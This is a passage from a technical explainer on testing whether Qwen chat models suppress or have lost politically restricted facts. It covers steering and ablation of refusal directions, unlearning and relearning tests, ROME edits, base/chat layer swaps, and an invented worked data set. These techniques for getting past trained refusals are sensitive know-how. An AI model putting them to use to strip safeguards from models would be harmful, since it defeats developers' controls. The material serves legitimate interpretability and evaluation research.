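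A difference between the two formulas may explain the different results. Subtracting a fixed vector moves every activation by the same distance, while ablation moves each activation in proportion to its own component. At a strength of 8, for example, ablation moves an activation with a component of 2 by 16 and one with a component of 6 by 48. When ablation covers every token, it therefore moves the tokens that carry the most political signal furthest, and "Tiananmen" is likely to be one of them. The model also needs those tokens to determine what the question is about.

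The language of the question could matter for the same reason. In a test with only 16 pairs of prompts, Frank found higher activation for Chinese questions about Tiananmen and Xi Jinping than for the same questions in English, but no difference on harmless subjects. If the component along the direction is also larger for the Chinese questions, a strength that suits the English version will be too high for the Chinese one.

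### Past the facts and into denial

Qwen3.5-9B normally gives the official line. In the unreviewed study by s314, steering it against the political directions produced partial or factual answers at a strength of about α = −12. With stronger steering, the model began to deny the events, and at still greater strengths its text became incoherent.

The answers at −12 show that the model had learned at least the facts they contained. A tester who tried only one of the stronger settings would have seen the model drop its usual answer but still deny what happened, and would naturally have concluded that it had learned nothing else.

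The denials fit the idea of a second trained response better than any of the Qwen3-8B results do. Post-training may have taught the model to deny events outright as well as to give a smoother official account, and strong enough steering could trigger the denial. The denials could also be a side effect of pushing activations far outside their range in training. If the denials repeat phrases from the model's unsteered answers on restricted subjects, they are probably a trained response. If the model also denies the fall of the Berlin Wall at the same steering setting, the steering has probably damaged the model.

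The −12 in this study, the 12 in Frank's ablation sweep and the 35 in Frank's later experiment are on three different scales. In this study, α multiplies a vector that the tester adds, and the minus sign means a push away from the official line. In the ablation formula, α multiplies whatever component the activation already has.

A tester can compare such figures by converting them to distances. Suppose the average component is 4 for sensitive questions and −1 for neutral ones, a gap of 5. Ablation at a strength of 1 moves the average sensitive question by 4, or 0.8 times the gap. Ablation at a strength of 8 moves it by 32, or 6.4 times the gap. Adding −12 times a vector of length 1 moves it by 12, or 2.4 times the gap. By this measure, ablation at 8 is the strongest of the three, even though 8 is a smaller number than 12.

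### Why Taiwan resisted and Hong Kong didn't

A strength that works for one subject may have almost no effect on another. At α = −10 in the Qwen3.5-9B study, 86% of answers about Hong Kong departed from the official line, compared with 9% of answers about Taiwan.

The low figure for Taiwan is not evidence that the model lacks facts about Taiwan. Disputes about Taiwan often concern its status, so leaving the official line would require the model to change its position rather than recall an event. The model may also have a stronger signal for Taiwan, or store it along a direction that the steering didn't cover. Steering more strongly, or using a direction extracted only from questions about Taiwan, would help separate these possibilities.

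Qwen3-8B also treats subjects differently. When Frank pushed its activations towards refusal, different subjects began to produce refusals at different strengths.

Averages across subjects can therefore mislead. Suppose the model gives the facts about Hong Kong at a strength of 8 but starts giving made-up answers about it at 12, while the facts about Taiwan appear only at 16. No single strength works for both. At 14, a tester would get made-up answers about Hong Kong and the official line on Taiwan, and might wrongly conclude that the model lacks both sets of facts.

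### Checks that separate the explanations

Four checks give different results depending on why the answers are false. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model like Qwen3-8B.

| Explanation | Strength sweep from 0 upwards | Naming the country of the event | Neutral history, pushed equally far | Another method of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are gone | Guesses as soon as refusals stop | Usually right | Accurate | Only guesses |
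| The direction carries the subject | Subject already fading at 1 | Wrong | Errors mainly about China | Facts return |
| The push is too strong | Facts at low strengths, errors at high ones | Right at first, then wrong | Errors everywhere | Facts return |
| Another trained response takes over | Refusal gives way to stock denials | Usually right | Accurate | Facts return |

The strength sweep should start well below the settings Frank used, for instance at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, because a narrow range where facts appear is easy to miss. Each step should record correct facts, false statements and refusals separately. If the model still refuses at 1 and is already off topic at 2, that direction may have no good setting, and the tester needs a better direction. Contrasting refused questions about 1989 with answered questions about visiting Tiananmen Square would at least keep the place itself out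 of the direction. In Frank's later work, a tourism question about Tiananmen produced a much weaker signal than one about 1989, which suggests that the model makes this distinction.

The next check is to ask a question that names the event without asking for the restricted fact, such as "Which country was the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown in?" A model that answers "the United States" no longer recognizes which event the question is about, so its failure to describe the crackdown is not evidence of whether it knows the facts. If it answers "China" but then invents the details, it still recognizes the event, and the false details have another cause. Asking the model to repeat the event's name is less useful, because it can copy the name from the prompt without retrieving anything about the event.

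The tester has to move neutral history questions the same distance as sensitive ones, which takes more than using the same α. If the average component is 4 for sensitive questions and −1 for neutral ones, ablation at a strength of 8 moves the sensitive questions by −32 and the neutral ones by +8, a quarter as far and in the opposite direction. The tester should instead subtract 32v from both. The neutral questions should include some about China, such as the founding of the Ming dynasty, and some about other countries. If the model confuses the Ming dynasty with the Tudors but still places the French Revolution in France, the direction carries something about China. The push is too strong if the model gets both wrong.

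A tester can check independently whether the model has the knowledge by leaving the direction unchanged and either training the same copy of Qwen3-8B to be honest or giving it an unfinished document to complete. If the model then states a specific fact it could not have guessed, that fact was already in its weights when it wrote about Pearl Harbor.

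## Comparing with models whose knowledge was removed on purpose

If every attempt to recover a fact fails, a tester needs to know how a model that lacks the fact would do on the same tests. Outsiders have no copy of Qwen trained without text about Tiananmen. But researchers have built models that lack other knowledge, by filtering it out of the training text, removing it with further training, or overwriting single facts.

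### Models that never learned the facts

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full text and the others on text from which they had filtered out documents related to biological weapons.

The filter started with a blocklist of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which cut 8.4% of the main training text. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. This study suggests that a developer willing to discard some harmless pages could exclude enough objectionable material from its training text, although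 Ablove and colleagues doubted that a Chinese developer could exclude everything objectionable.

A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of the missing knowledge by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore also used a version that scores each answer without showing the model the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss on unrelated subjects.

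The researchers then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of general encyclopedia articles. This didn't change the filtered models' scores on the missing subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations on a chosen subject. The restricted Qwen model that regained many facts after honesty training on unrelated subjects behaved much more like the circuit-broken models than like the filtered ones.

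The filtered models also learned the missing subject slowly when trained on it directly. They resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier post-training safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps.

The filtered models could use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking impaired this ability too. A similar test for political restrictions would put an encyclopedia paragraph about Charter 08 in the prompt and ask what the charter called for. If a model refuses even though the answer is in its prompt, it has a restriction, whether or not its weights contain the facts. An answer would not show that the model knows the facts, since it may have taken them from the paragraph.

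One failed experiment in the study suggests that a model can score higher without knowing more. The researchers trained models on deliberately false biology to reduce their knowledge further, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false text made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions. Similarly, training a Chinese model on more official prose could improve its score on a quiz about 1989 without teaching it anything true.

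### A model can refuse what it doesn't know

A model can be restricted on a topic and also lack the facts about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried discarding whole documents, and they also tried filtering single tokens, either by not training on medical tokens or by replacing them with a placeholder.

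A linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens in the filtered models almost as well as in an unfiltered one. The researchers then trained the chat versions to refuse health questions. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and didn't start refusing ordinary requests.

They suggest that the filtered model learns to separate text it has trained on from text it hasn't. It was poor at finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease. A model trained on censored text might similarly recognise a dissident's name as unfamiliar and refuse, without being able to tell whether the person is a lawyer or a journalist. So even a reliable refusal isn't evidence that the model is suppressing something it knows.

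The study also compared how fast the models relearned medicine. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the largest model with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning. A model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model.

That last figure is far below the gap that O'Brien and colleagues found, also with document filtering. The studies used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of recovery, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more text than necessary. A filter that misses scattered sentences may leave a model with enough knowledge to relearn the subject quickly. Rathi and Radford mention that the early model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases in English documents. Similarly, if a developer deletes articles about Tiananmen but keeps a travel guide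 with one sentence on 1989, the model's knowledge could look suppressed rather than removed on a relearning test.

### How one unlearning method works

Unlearning methods start with a model that has the knowledge and try to remove it. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, does this by scrambling activations. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

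loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + β‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the model's activation at one chosen layer. "Forget" stands for text on the subject to be unlearned and "retain" for other text. The vector u is a random vector of length 1, drawn before training starts, and c sets the size of the target.

The first term pushes the activation for every forget text towards the same point, c·u. If an activation is (4, 1, 2), u is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 0, 8) and the term equals 4 + 1 + 36 = 41. Training changes the weights until the activation is close to the target.

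The second term keeps the activation for other text close to h₀, the activation in a frozen copy of the original model, so that the model still works on everything else. The coefficient β sets the term's weight.

RMU's loss depends only on the chosen layer and the layers before it, so training can't change later layers. Facts in later MLP blocks remain intact, but those blocks now receive a meaningless vector. RMU therefore disrupts the middle of the network, and a model that has "forgotten" a subject may still contain much of the knowledge.

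### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the final weights would not be predictably different had the true answer been 1949. In their notation, with U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the answer, the mutual information is zero:

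I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so researchers estimate it with a retraining test. They make a model unlearn a set of facts that are unrelated to each other, such as the years of events in the twentieth century. Then they retrain it on four fifths of those facts and ask it about the remaining fifth. The retraining text doesn't contain those answers, so a correct answer has to come from knowledge that remained in the weights after unlearning or from luck.

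They tried RMU, a method that trains the model to find the forget text less likely, and a method that trains it on wrong answers. Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for evaluation. For knowledge from pretraining, every method left a recovery rate of at least 88%:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

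A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so if the original model scores 80%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 31%. The 88% rate is still far above what guessing would produce.

Of the three methods, training on wrong answers is the most like teaching an official line. It lowered accuracy the least, and retraining brought the true answers back. This supports the idea that a model can learn to give a false account without losing the true one.

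The test needs a control because learning some facts can help a model guess others. Deeb and Roger built one from random birthdays of invented people. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining. Political facts would need the same check. Chinese police detained many human rights lawyers in July 2015, so a model retrained on some of their cases could learn to guess 2015 as the year for the rest.

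The birthdays also produced the only low recovery rates. The researchers first had to teach the model these birthdays by fine-tuning, and two of the three removal methods then left rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Facts from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, an official account that a developer added in post-training could be easier to remove than what the model learned about the same subject in pretraining.

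In another experiment, Deeb and Roger built something very close to a late gate. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze that half and trained the second half to hide some birthdays while still stating others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining brought it back to 83%.

A retraining test that fails to recover facts is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger expect that the test could miss facts if each one were suppressed in a different part of the network, since restoring one wouldn't restore the others.

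### Does unlearning erase facts or block their retrieval?

Hong and colleagues reached their conclusion about MLP coefficients by repairing unlearned models piece by piece. They had two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, unlearn ten familiar subjects each, such as Harry Potter. Then they copied parts of the original model back in, five neighbouring layers at a time. They scored each repair by comparing the logits with those of the original model:

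recovery score = 1 − (distance after the repair ÷ distance before the repair)

Restoring only the value vectors produced scores below 0.001 at every depth. This doesn't show that the vectors were intact, because even a restored vector adds almost nothing to the output when its coefficient is near zero. When the researchers instead restored the coefficients in the last two or three layers and left the value vectors as they were after unlearning, the score rose to 0.8 or more, so the value vectors must still have been usable.

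However, the restored coefficients came from a model that knew the answers, and coefficients that select the value vectors for "Rowling" nearly supply the name. Deeb and Roger's retraining test avoids this problem because it puts nothing from the original model into the unlearned one. The score also favors repairs just before the output over earlier ones, because it compares logits.

Lee and colleagues copy activations in the other direction, from the unlearned model into the original. They give both models the same text, including the correct answer. At each layer, they replace the original model's activations with the unlearned model's at the positions where the original predicts the answer, and measure how much the answer's log-probability falls. They repeat this with activations from a model that never saw the facts. If the unlearned model's activations lower the log-probability by 0.4,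 and those from the model that never saw the facts lower it by 2, the layer counts as 20% erased.

The most relevant case is a model trained to reply "I don't know", which resembles training a model to refuse. Its average erasure score was 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the knowledge was almost intact. The score was 0.025 for people's names, and only yes-or-no questions scored high, at 0.624, perhaps because "I don't know" contradicts a "yes" but not a name.

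They also show that the logit lens can make hidden information look erased. For the answer "historical fiction", the lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, while copying the activations gave 0.209. Unlearning had changed the form of the information, so the output layer couldn't decode it from activations in the middle of the network, but later layers still could.

For a Chinese model, a tester could copy activations from the chat model into the base model and compare the effect on restricted facts with the effect on equally obscure unrestricted ones. There is no model that was never trained on the restricted facts to set the scale, but Lee and colleagues found that the ranking of 150 unlearned models hardly changed without such a reference. If the chat model's activations do equally little damage to both kinds of answer, the chat model still represents the restricted facts. More damage to answers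 about the restricted facts would be ambiguous, because routing in the middle layers could keep the model from retrieving a fact that its weights contain.

### Newer evidence on hiding and erasing

Most later work also finds that unlearning hides knowledge more than it erases it. Jang and colleagues reached that conclusion for most of the methods they tested. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods brought accuracy below 40%, where guessing would give 35%. One round of training on similar but different material raised accuracy above 45%, and five rounds raised it to about 50%. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40% throughout.

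Some methods resist relearning better than others, and models with similar accuracy on the forgotten facts may differ in what they retain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two versions of unlearning when their accuracy on those facts was nearly identical. After Deeb and Roger's retraining, one recovered less than the other. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual choice as one between letting the knowledge come back and damaging the rest of the model.

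Scoring below chance is another sign that knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used the logit lens on questions where guessing would be right half the time. After one common unlearning method, accuracy in layers 18 to 27 was only about 20%. A model without the information couldn't avoid the right answer so consistently. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) similarly found that models unlearned with suppression methods gave the material a much lower probability than a model that had never seen it.

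This sign is less reliable for political facts. A model whose training data gave only the official death toll will also choose it over the documented one, which it never learned. The wrong options in such a test should therefore be answers that no government promotes, such as a wrong year or another person's name.

### Editing a single fact

Model editing replaces one fact in a model and leaves the rest unchanged. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME first looks for where the model recalls a fact, using causal tracing, a form of patching with three runs. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the steps.

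The unfinished sentence "Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in" can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. In the clean run, the model gives "2010" a probability of 60%. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the tokens of the name lowers this to 4%. The third run keeps the noise, but the tester copies in one activation from the clean run, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "2010" rises to 40%, restoring that activation has recovered 36 percentage points. Repeating this for every token and layer shows which activations help restore the answer. For factual sentences, the effect is strong in the MLP blocks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

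ROME then changes one of those MLP blocks. It treats the block's second matrix, W, as a store that turns a key k, the pattern of coefficients for a subject, into a value Wk. To replace the value for one key k\* with a new value v\*, it sets:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a table of how keys vary together in ordinary text. It steers the change away from patterns that many other subjects use. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v\*. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

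If we leave out C for simplicity, the effect on any other key depends on how much it overlaps with k\*. With k\* = (2, 1), the key (1, −2) is at right angles to k\* and keeps its old value, while the key (2, 0) receives 80% of the change. An edit can therefore spread to similar subjects, so the researchers also tested neighbouring facts. When they fine-tuned the model GPT-J instead of editing it, they changed every target fact but made nearly 90% of the answers about neighbouring subjects wrong.

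ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL carried over best to new wordings when they were made near layer 18, in the region that tracing had highlighted. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference and found that the layer where tracing locates a fact doesn't predict the layer where editing that fact works best. They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary or better than any other.

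The residual stream makes this less surprising, since an edit at layer 5 can write a new answer that later layers pass on, even if the old answer came from layer 18. The edit overrides the fact without changing the part of the model that stores it.

The same gap exists in arguments about political restrictions. Frank and s314 both changed responses by intervening in the middle layers, but post-training may have put the restriction elsewhere. Hase and colleagues' finding concerns edits to weights and facts, so it doesn't refute either study. But it does mean that a successful intervention at one location isn't enough to show that the restriction is there.

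If steering at layer 15 makes a model name Charter 08 and the Czechoslovak charter that inspired it, the model had already learned about both, wherever it stores them. But telling late gating from mid-depth routing requires some evidence about depth, and evidence from several kinds of intervention is safer than evidence from one.

### Swapping layers between the base and chat models

A base model and its chat model usually have the same architecture, so a tester can build a mixture of the two. For each layer:

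weights = base weights + g × (chat weights − base weights)

Setting g to 1 in every layer gives the chat model, and setting it to 0 in every layer gives the base model. Setting it to 0 only in the last layers undoes the changes post-training made there and keeps those it made in earlier layers. Testing values between 0 and 1 shows whether the restriction fades gradually or disappears at once.

Researchers have used such mixtures for other purposes. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) copied blocks of layers from a reasoning model into a matched chat model, moving the block two layers at a time, without further training. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) restored base weights in the chat versions of Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B to study how models revise text. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) switched single components between two versions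 of a model and could limit the switch to some tokens.

In Qwen3-8B, a six-layer block moved two layers at a time can take 16 positions. At each position, the tester would ask the restricted questions and count the specific, correct facts in the answers. Layers from different models may not work together, so the tester would also ask about Kent State and similar events to check that the combined model still works. Unfinished documents are better prompts than chat questions here, because the base model never learned the chat format.

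Unlike activation steering, these swaps may add facts from the base layers. If post-training had erased a fact from layer 20, restoring that layer would bring it back, and the result would look the same as lifting a restriction. A swap can therefore show where post-training made the difference, but not whether it suppressed the fact or erased it. The retraining test is needed to distinguish the two, because it uses only the chat model's own weights.

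A tester can also check the tests on facts that the model is known to contain. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains a base model on invented documents and adds the resulting weight change to the chat model. A tester could do the same with documents about an invented protest in a real Chinese town. If the chat model then refused to discuss the protest, the tester would know that the facts were there and could see how many of them each test recovered. Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest some caution, because facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to lose than those learned in pretraining.

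### Relearning true and shuffled facts

How fast a model relearns something is hard to interpret alone because, as Deeb and Roger point out, no number of training steps reliably separates hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Comparing the model with one that never saw the facts would solve this. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) could make that comparison because it trained its own small models on filtered data.

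For a commercial model, shuffled facts can substitute for this comparison. Suppose a tester has the detention years of 400 little-known political prisoners. The tester trains one copy of the chat model on the true list and another on a list with the same names and years paired wrongly. Both lists would be equally hard for a model that had never learned the years. If the copy trained on the true list learns clearly faster, the weights already contained some information about which year belongs to which prisoner. This closely follows Deeb and Roger's definition, because it tests whether the weights would have been different had the answers been different.

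The tester should exchange years only between similar people, such as lawyers from the same province. Otherwise the true list could be easier to learn simply because it is more plausible. Repeating the test with several shuffles would show how much the learning speed varies by chance. As with the probe for detention years, repeating it with prisoners from other countries would show how large the difference between the true and shuffled lists is for facts the model does know.

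### Predicted results

The table separates facts that post-training erased from facts that the base model never learned, because layer swaps treat them differently.

| Test | Late gating | Mid-depth routing | Erased in post-training | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights in the last layers of the chat model | Facts return | Little change | Facts return only if the erasure was there | Guesses |
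| Base weights in its middle layers | Little change, unless the gate loses its signal | Facts return | Facts return only if the erasure was there | Guesses |
| Chat weights in the last layers of the base model | Facts disappear, if the base model supplies the signal | Facts remain | Facts disappear only if the erasure was there | Guesses before and after |
| Retraining on other restricted facts | Facts return | Facts return | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
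| True list against shuffled list | True list faster | True list faster | Equal | Equal |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model may still withhold it | Model may still withhold it | Model uses it, unless it also has a restriction | Model uses it, unless it also has a restriction |

The two rows on retraining and shuffled lists help most in deciding whether the knowledge is gone, and the layer swaps help most in deciding where post-training acts. If post-training weakened facts without removing them, the results would fall between the columns. The model might learn the true list only slightly faster than a shuffled one, and retraining might bring back only a few of many facts.

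Most of these tests do not yet seem to have been run on models with political restrictions. Researchers have ablated, steered and patched activations in such models, and Casademunt and colleagues have retrained them on unrelated conversations. That retraining is close to Deeb and Roger's test and is stricter in one respect, since it used no restricted facts, but it lacked their control model. The shuffled list would be the easiest of the remaining tests to run on an open-weight model, because it needs neither the base model nor a judge to read long answers.

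## Reaching a verdict on one model, with a worked example

A tester who wants a verdict on one model can start with the tests that take the least work to run, and use the more laborious ones only on the facts that the first tests miss.

### The order of the tests

| Step | Test | What it takes | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask the chat model, without search or filters | The weights and a question list | Which facts it states openly |
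| 2 | Give the base model unfinished sentences | The base model's weights | Which facts existed before post-training |
| 3 | Give the chat model the same sentences, and other languages | Nothing new | Which withheld facts it has kept |
| 4 | Fine-tune the chat model on unrelated conversations | One training run | More of the facts it has kept |
| 5 | Intervene at middle depth, with a random direction of equal size as a control | Matched questions, and separate facts for choosing the strength | Whether the restriction depends on a signal there |
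| 6 | Repeat the intervention at other depths | More runs of step 5 | Roughly where the restriction acts |
| 7 | Retrain on recovered facts, or on true and shuffled lists | Several training runs | Facts that nothing else brought back |

Someone who only wants to know whether the model still has the facts can skip steps 5 and 6, which are about mechanism. A tester who does run them should include the facts that earlier steps recovered. Otherwise, the intervention is tested only on the facts that are hardest to recover, and it looks weaker than it is.

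Calderon and colleagues put the cost of questioning a frontier model on 2,150 facts at about $500, with ten questions per fact and eight replies per question. At that rate, 120 facts would cost about $28.

Their scoring rule divides the number of correct replies by the number of replies that attempt an answer, so a model that refuses seven times and answers correctly once would score 100%. That is reasonable for a test of memory, but it hides the restriction, so the rule needs to change for restricted models. In the example below, a fact counts as stated only if at least five of eight replies contain it, so refusals count against the model. This threshold is strict, because a fact that appears in only two replies may still be in the weights.

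Another AI model can do most of the marking. Calderon and colleagues found that a grader from Google and one from OpenAI agreed on 98.2% of short factual answers. Refusals are harder to mark. After people checked the automated refusal labels in *How Alignment Routes*, Frank estimated that 97% were right for Qwen3-8B's answers but only 88% for Phi-4-mini's. A tester should therefore check the grader separately on each model.

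The tester should also decide in advance which layers count as late. Cyberey and Evans selected a steering layer for each of eight models, and in three of them it was exactly three quarters of the way through, such as layer 21 of 28. Whether such a layer falls in the last quarter depends on whether layers are counted from zero or from one.

### An invented data set

The model and all the numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 60 sensitive facts and 60 control facts about equally little-known events in other countries. The base model completes sentences that stop just before each fact. The chat model gets the same sentences and ordinary questions.

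| Test | Sensitive facts stated | Control facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Chat model | 6 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Chat model, intervention at middle depth | 39 of the 48 | |
| Chat model, random direction of equal size | 7 of the 48 | |
| Chat model, same intervention in the last quarter of the layers | 8 of the 48 | |
| Chat model, unrelated fine-tuning | 43 of the 48 | |
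| Middle-depth intervention or fine-tuning, or both | 44 of the 48 | |

Suppose the six facts the chat model states openly are all among the base model's 48, and the chat model keeps stating them in every later test. Then the random direction restores only one withheld fact, the late intervention restores two, the middle-depth intervention restores 33, and fine-tuning restores 37.

The control facts show that post-training didn't cause general forgetting. Between the base model and the chat model, the count falls by 42 for sensitive facts and by one for controls.

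The base model's gap, 48 against 51, is only five percentage points. Newcombe's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for the difference between two shares, gives a 95% interval of −9 to +19 points. The data are therefore not good evidence that the developer filtered these facts out of the training text, but 60 facts are too few to rule out some filtering.

### Reading the results fact by fact

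The totals determine how many facts follow each pattern of results.

| Number of facts | Base model states it | Chat model states it | Middle-depth intervention | Unrelated fine-tuning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | No | No | | | Missing or hard to recall before post-training |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept and stated openly |
| 32 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Kept but withheld |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Kept but withheld |
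| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Kept but withheld |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No | Undecided |

Post-training can't explain why 12 of the facts are missing, because the base model didn't state them either. The base model also missed nine controls, so 12 is not an unusual number.

It may still have learned some of them. The next test, which Calderon and colleagues use for stored facts, gives the base model the original passage, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. If the model fails to complete it correctly, the tester can offer four possible answers. Models in the study that had trouble producing the answer to a reversed question could often pick it from a list. The researchers put the right answer in each position equally often so that a preference for, say, the first option wouldn't look like knowledge.

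A model that guesses would get about three of the 12 right, and would get seven or more right only about once in 70 tries if the wrong options are equally plausible. Any fact that passes should go back on the list for the chat model. If a fact fails both tests, the base model probably never learned it.

The chat model kept at least 44 of the 48 facts, or 92%, unless some of the recoveries were lucky guesses. To estimate the share for similar facts outside the list, the tester needs an interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula, based on the central limit theorem, gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests. If the model had kept all 48 facts, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no uncertainty remained.

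They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With p for the observed share, n for the number of facts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 44 of 48, the centre is 0.886 and the half-width is 0.081, so the interval runs from 80% to 97%. The usual formula would give 84% to 99%.

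Even the Wilson interval is too narrow if the facts come in groups. Suppose the 48 facts cover 12 events, four facts each, and results within an event have a correlation of 0.5. A common correction divides 48 by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, so the list carries about as much information as 19 independent facts. The interval widens to roughly 71% to 98%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model that includes the groups, because it was the only method in their simulations that stayed accurate for small grouped tests. Either way, the language model has kept most facts of this kind.

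Despite that result, the developer may have tried to erase them. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored what models could do before unlearning. The 43 recoveries could therefore come from either a failed attempt at erasure or a trained refusal.

Neither the intervention nor fine-tuning recovered the four undecided facts, and this doesn't look like chance. Fine-tuning missed only one of the 33 withheld facts that the intervention recovered, but four of the nine that the intervention missed. Post-training may have erased these four, or they may be harder for both methods to reach.

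Asking more often may not help. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model knows an answer perfectly but is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. The next step for the four is Deeb and Roger's retraining test. The tester checks that nobody could work out the four facts from the 44 the chat model has kept, trains the model on those 44, and then asks about the four. If a guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, the model has a 19% chance of getting at least one of the four right by luck, but only a 1.4% chance of getting two or more. One recovered fact would therefore be weak evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, and two would be fairly strong evidence.

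### What the depth contrast shows

The middle-depth intervention recovers 39 facts, and the same intervention in the last quarter recovers eight. Because both used the same 48 facts, the tester should compare the results fact by fact. At least 31 facts come back only with the middle-depth intervention, and at most two come back only with the late one. If depth made no difference and the facts were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten million tries.

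Frank used the same kind of paired comparison for the ten-head test on Phi-4-mini. Of 15 matched replies, 11 changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way. Even with so few replies, this result was very unlikely to have happened by chance.

The random direction recovered seven facts, six of which the model states anyway, so an arbitrary push of the same size doesn't explain the 39. The contrast favours mid-depth routing over late gating because cancelling a late block should bring back facts the model has already retrieved.

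It doesn't settle the question, though, because copies of the sensitivity signal could still keep a late gate working. The late push may also have been too weak. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, so a push of the same length changes a smaller share of it near the output. A fairer test would scale the late push to the length of the stream and compare it with an equally large push in a random direction at the same depth.

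A small result also needs a confidence interval. The late intervention brought back two of the 42 withheld facts, and the Wilson interval for that share runs from 1% to 16%, so some of the facts could be behind a late gate even if most are not. Frank's single-head test on Phi-4-mini was also imprecise, with an interval from 15 percentage points fewer refusals to 8 points more.

The next step would be to replace the weights in the last nine layers of this 36-layer model with the base model's weights. If the facts still didn't appear in its answers, it would be much less likely that post-training had installed a gate in those layers.

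### Changing the numbers

Two other versions of the data start with the same base and chat results but lead to different verdicts.

| Test | Original | Towards removal | Towards a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, sensitive and control facts | 48 and 51 | 48 and 51 | 48 and 51 |
| Chat model, sensitive and control facts | 6 and 50 | 6 and 50 | 6 and 50 |
| Middle-depth intervention | 39 | 9 | 24 |
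| Random direction | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Late intervention | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | 43 | 10 | 36 |
| At least one method, not counting the random direction | 44 | 11 | 40 |
| Undecided | 4 | 37 | 8 |

In the version that points to removal, the recovery methods bring back only five withheld facts. The drops from 39 to 9 and from 43 to 10 suggest that post-training erased most of the facts, since the base model had them.

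Before accepting this, the tester has to check that the methods worked. Suppose the intervention stops the model from refusing on 40 of the 42 withheld facts and leaves 49 control facts intact, but the new answers are wrong. That would be good evidence that the facts are missing or badly weakened. If the model still refused, the intervention would have failed and its nine facts would mean little. In either case, 37 undecided facts are enough to justify using the true and shuffled lists in step 7.

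If the base model produced only 14 sensitive facts but still 51 controls, that would point to a different kind of removal, in which most of the sensitive knowledge was missing before post-training began.

In the version that points to a mixture, the late intervention recovers 22 facts instead of eight. The totals alone don't show a mixture, because a single late gate could respond to both interventions.

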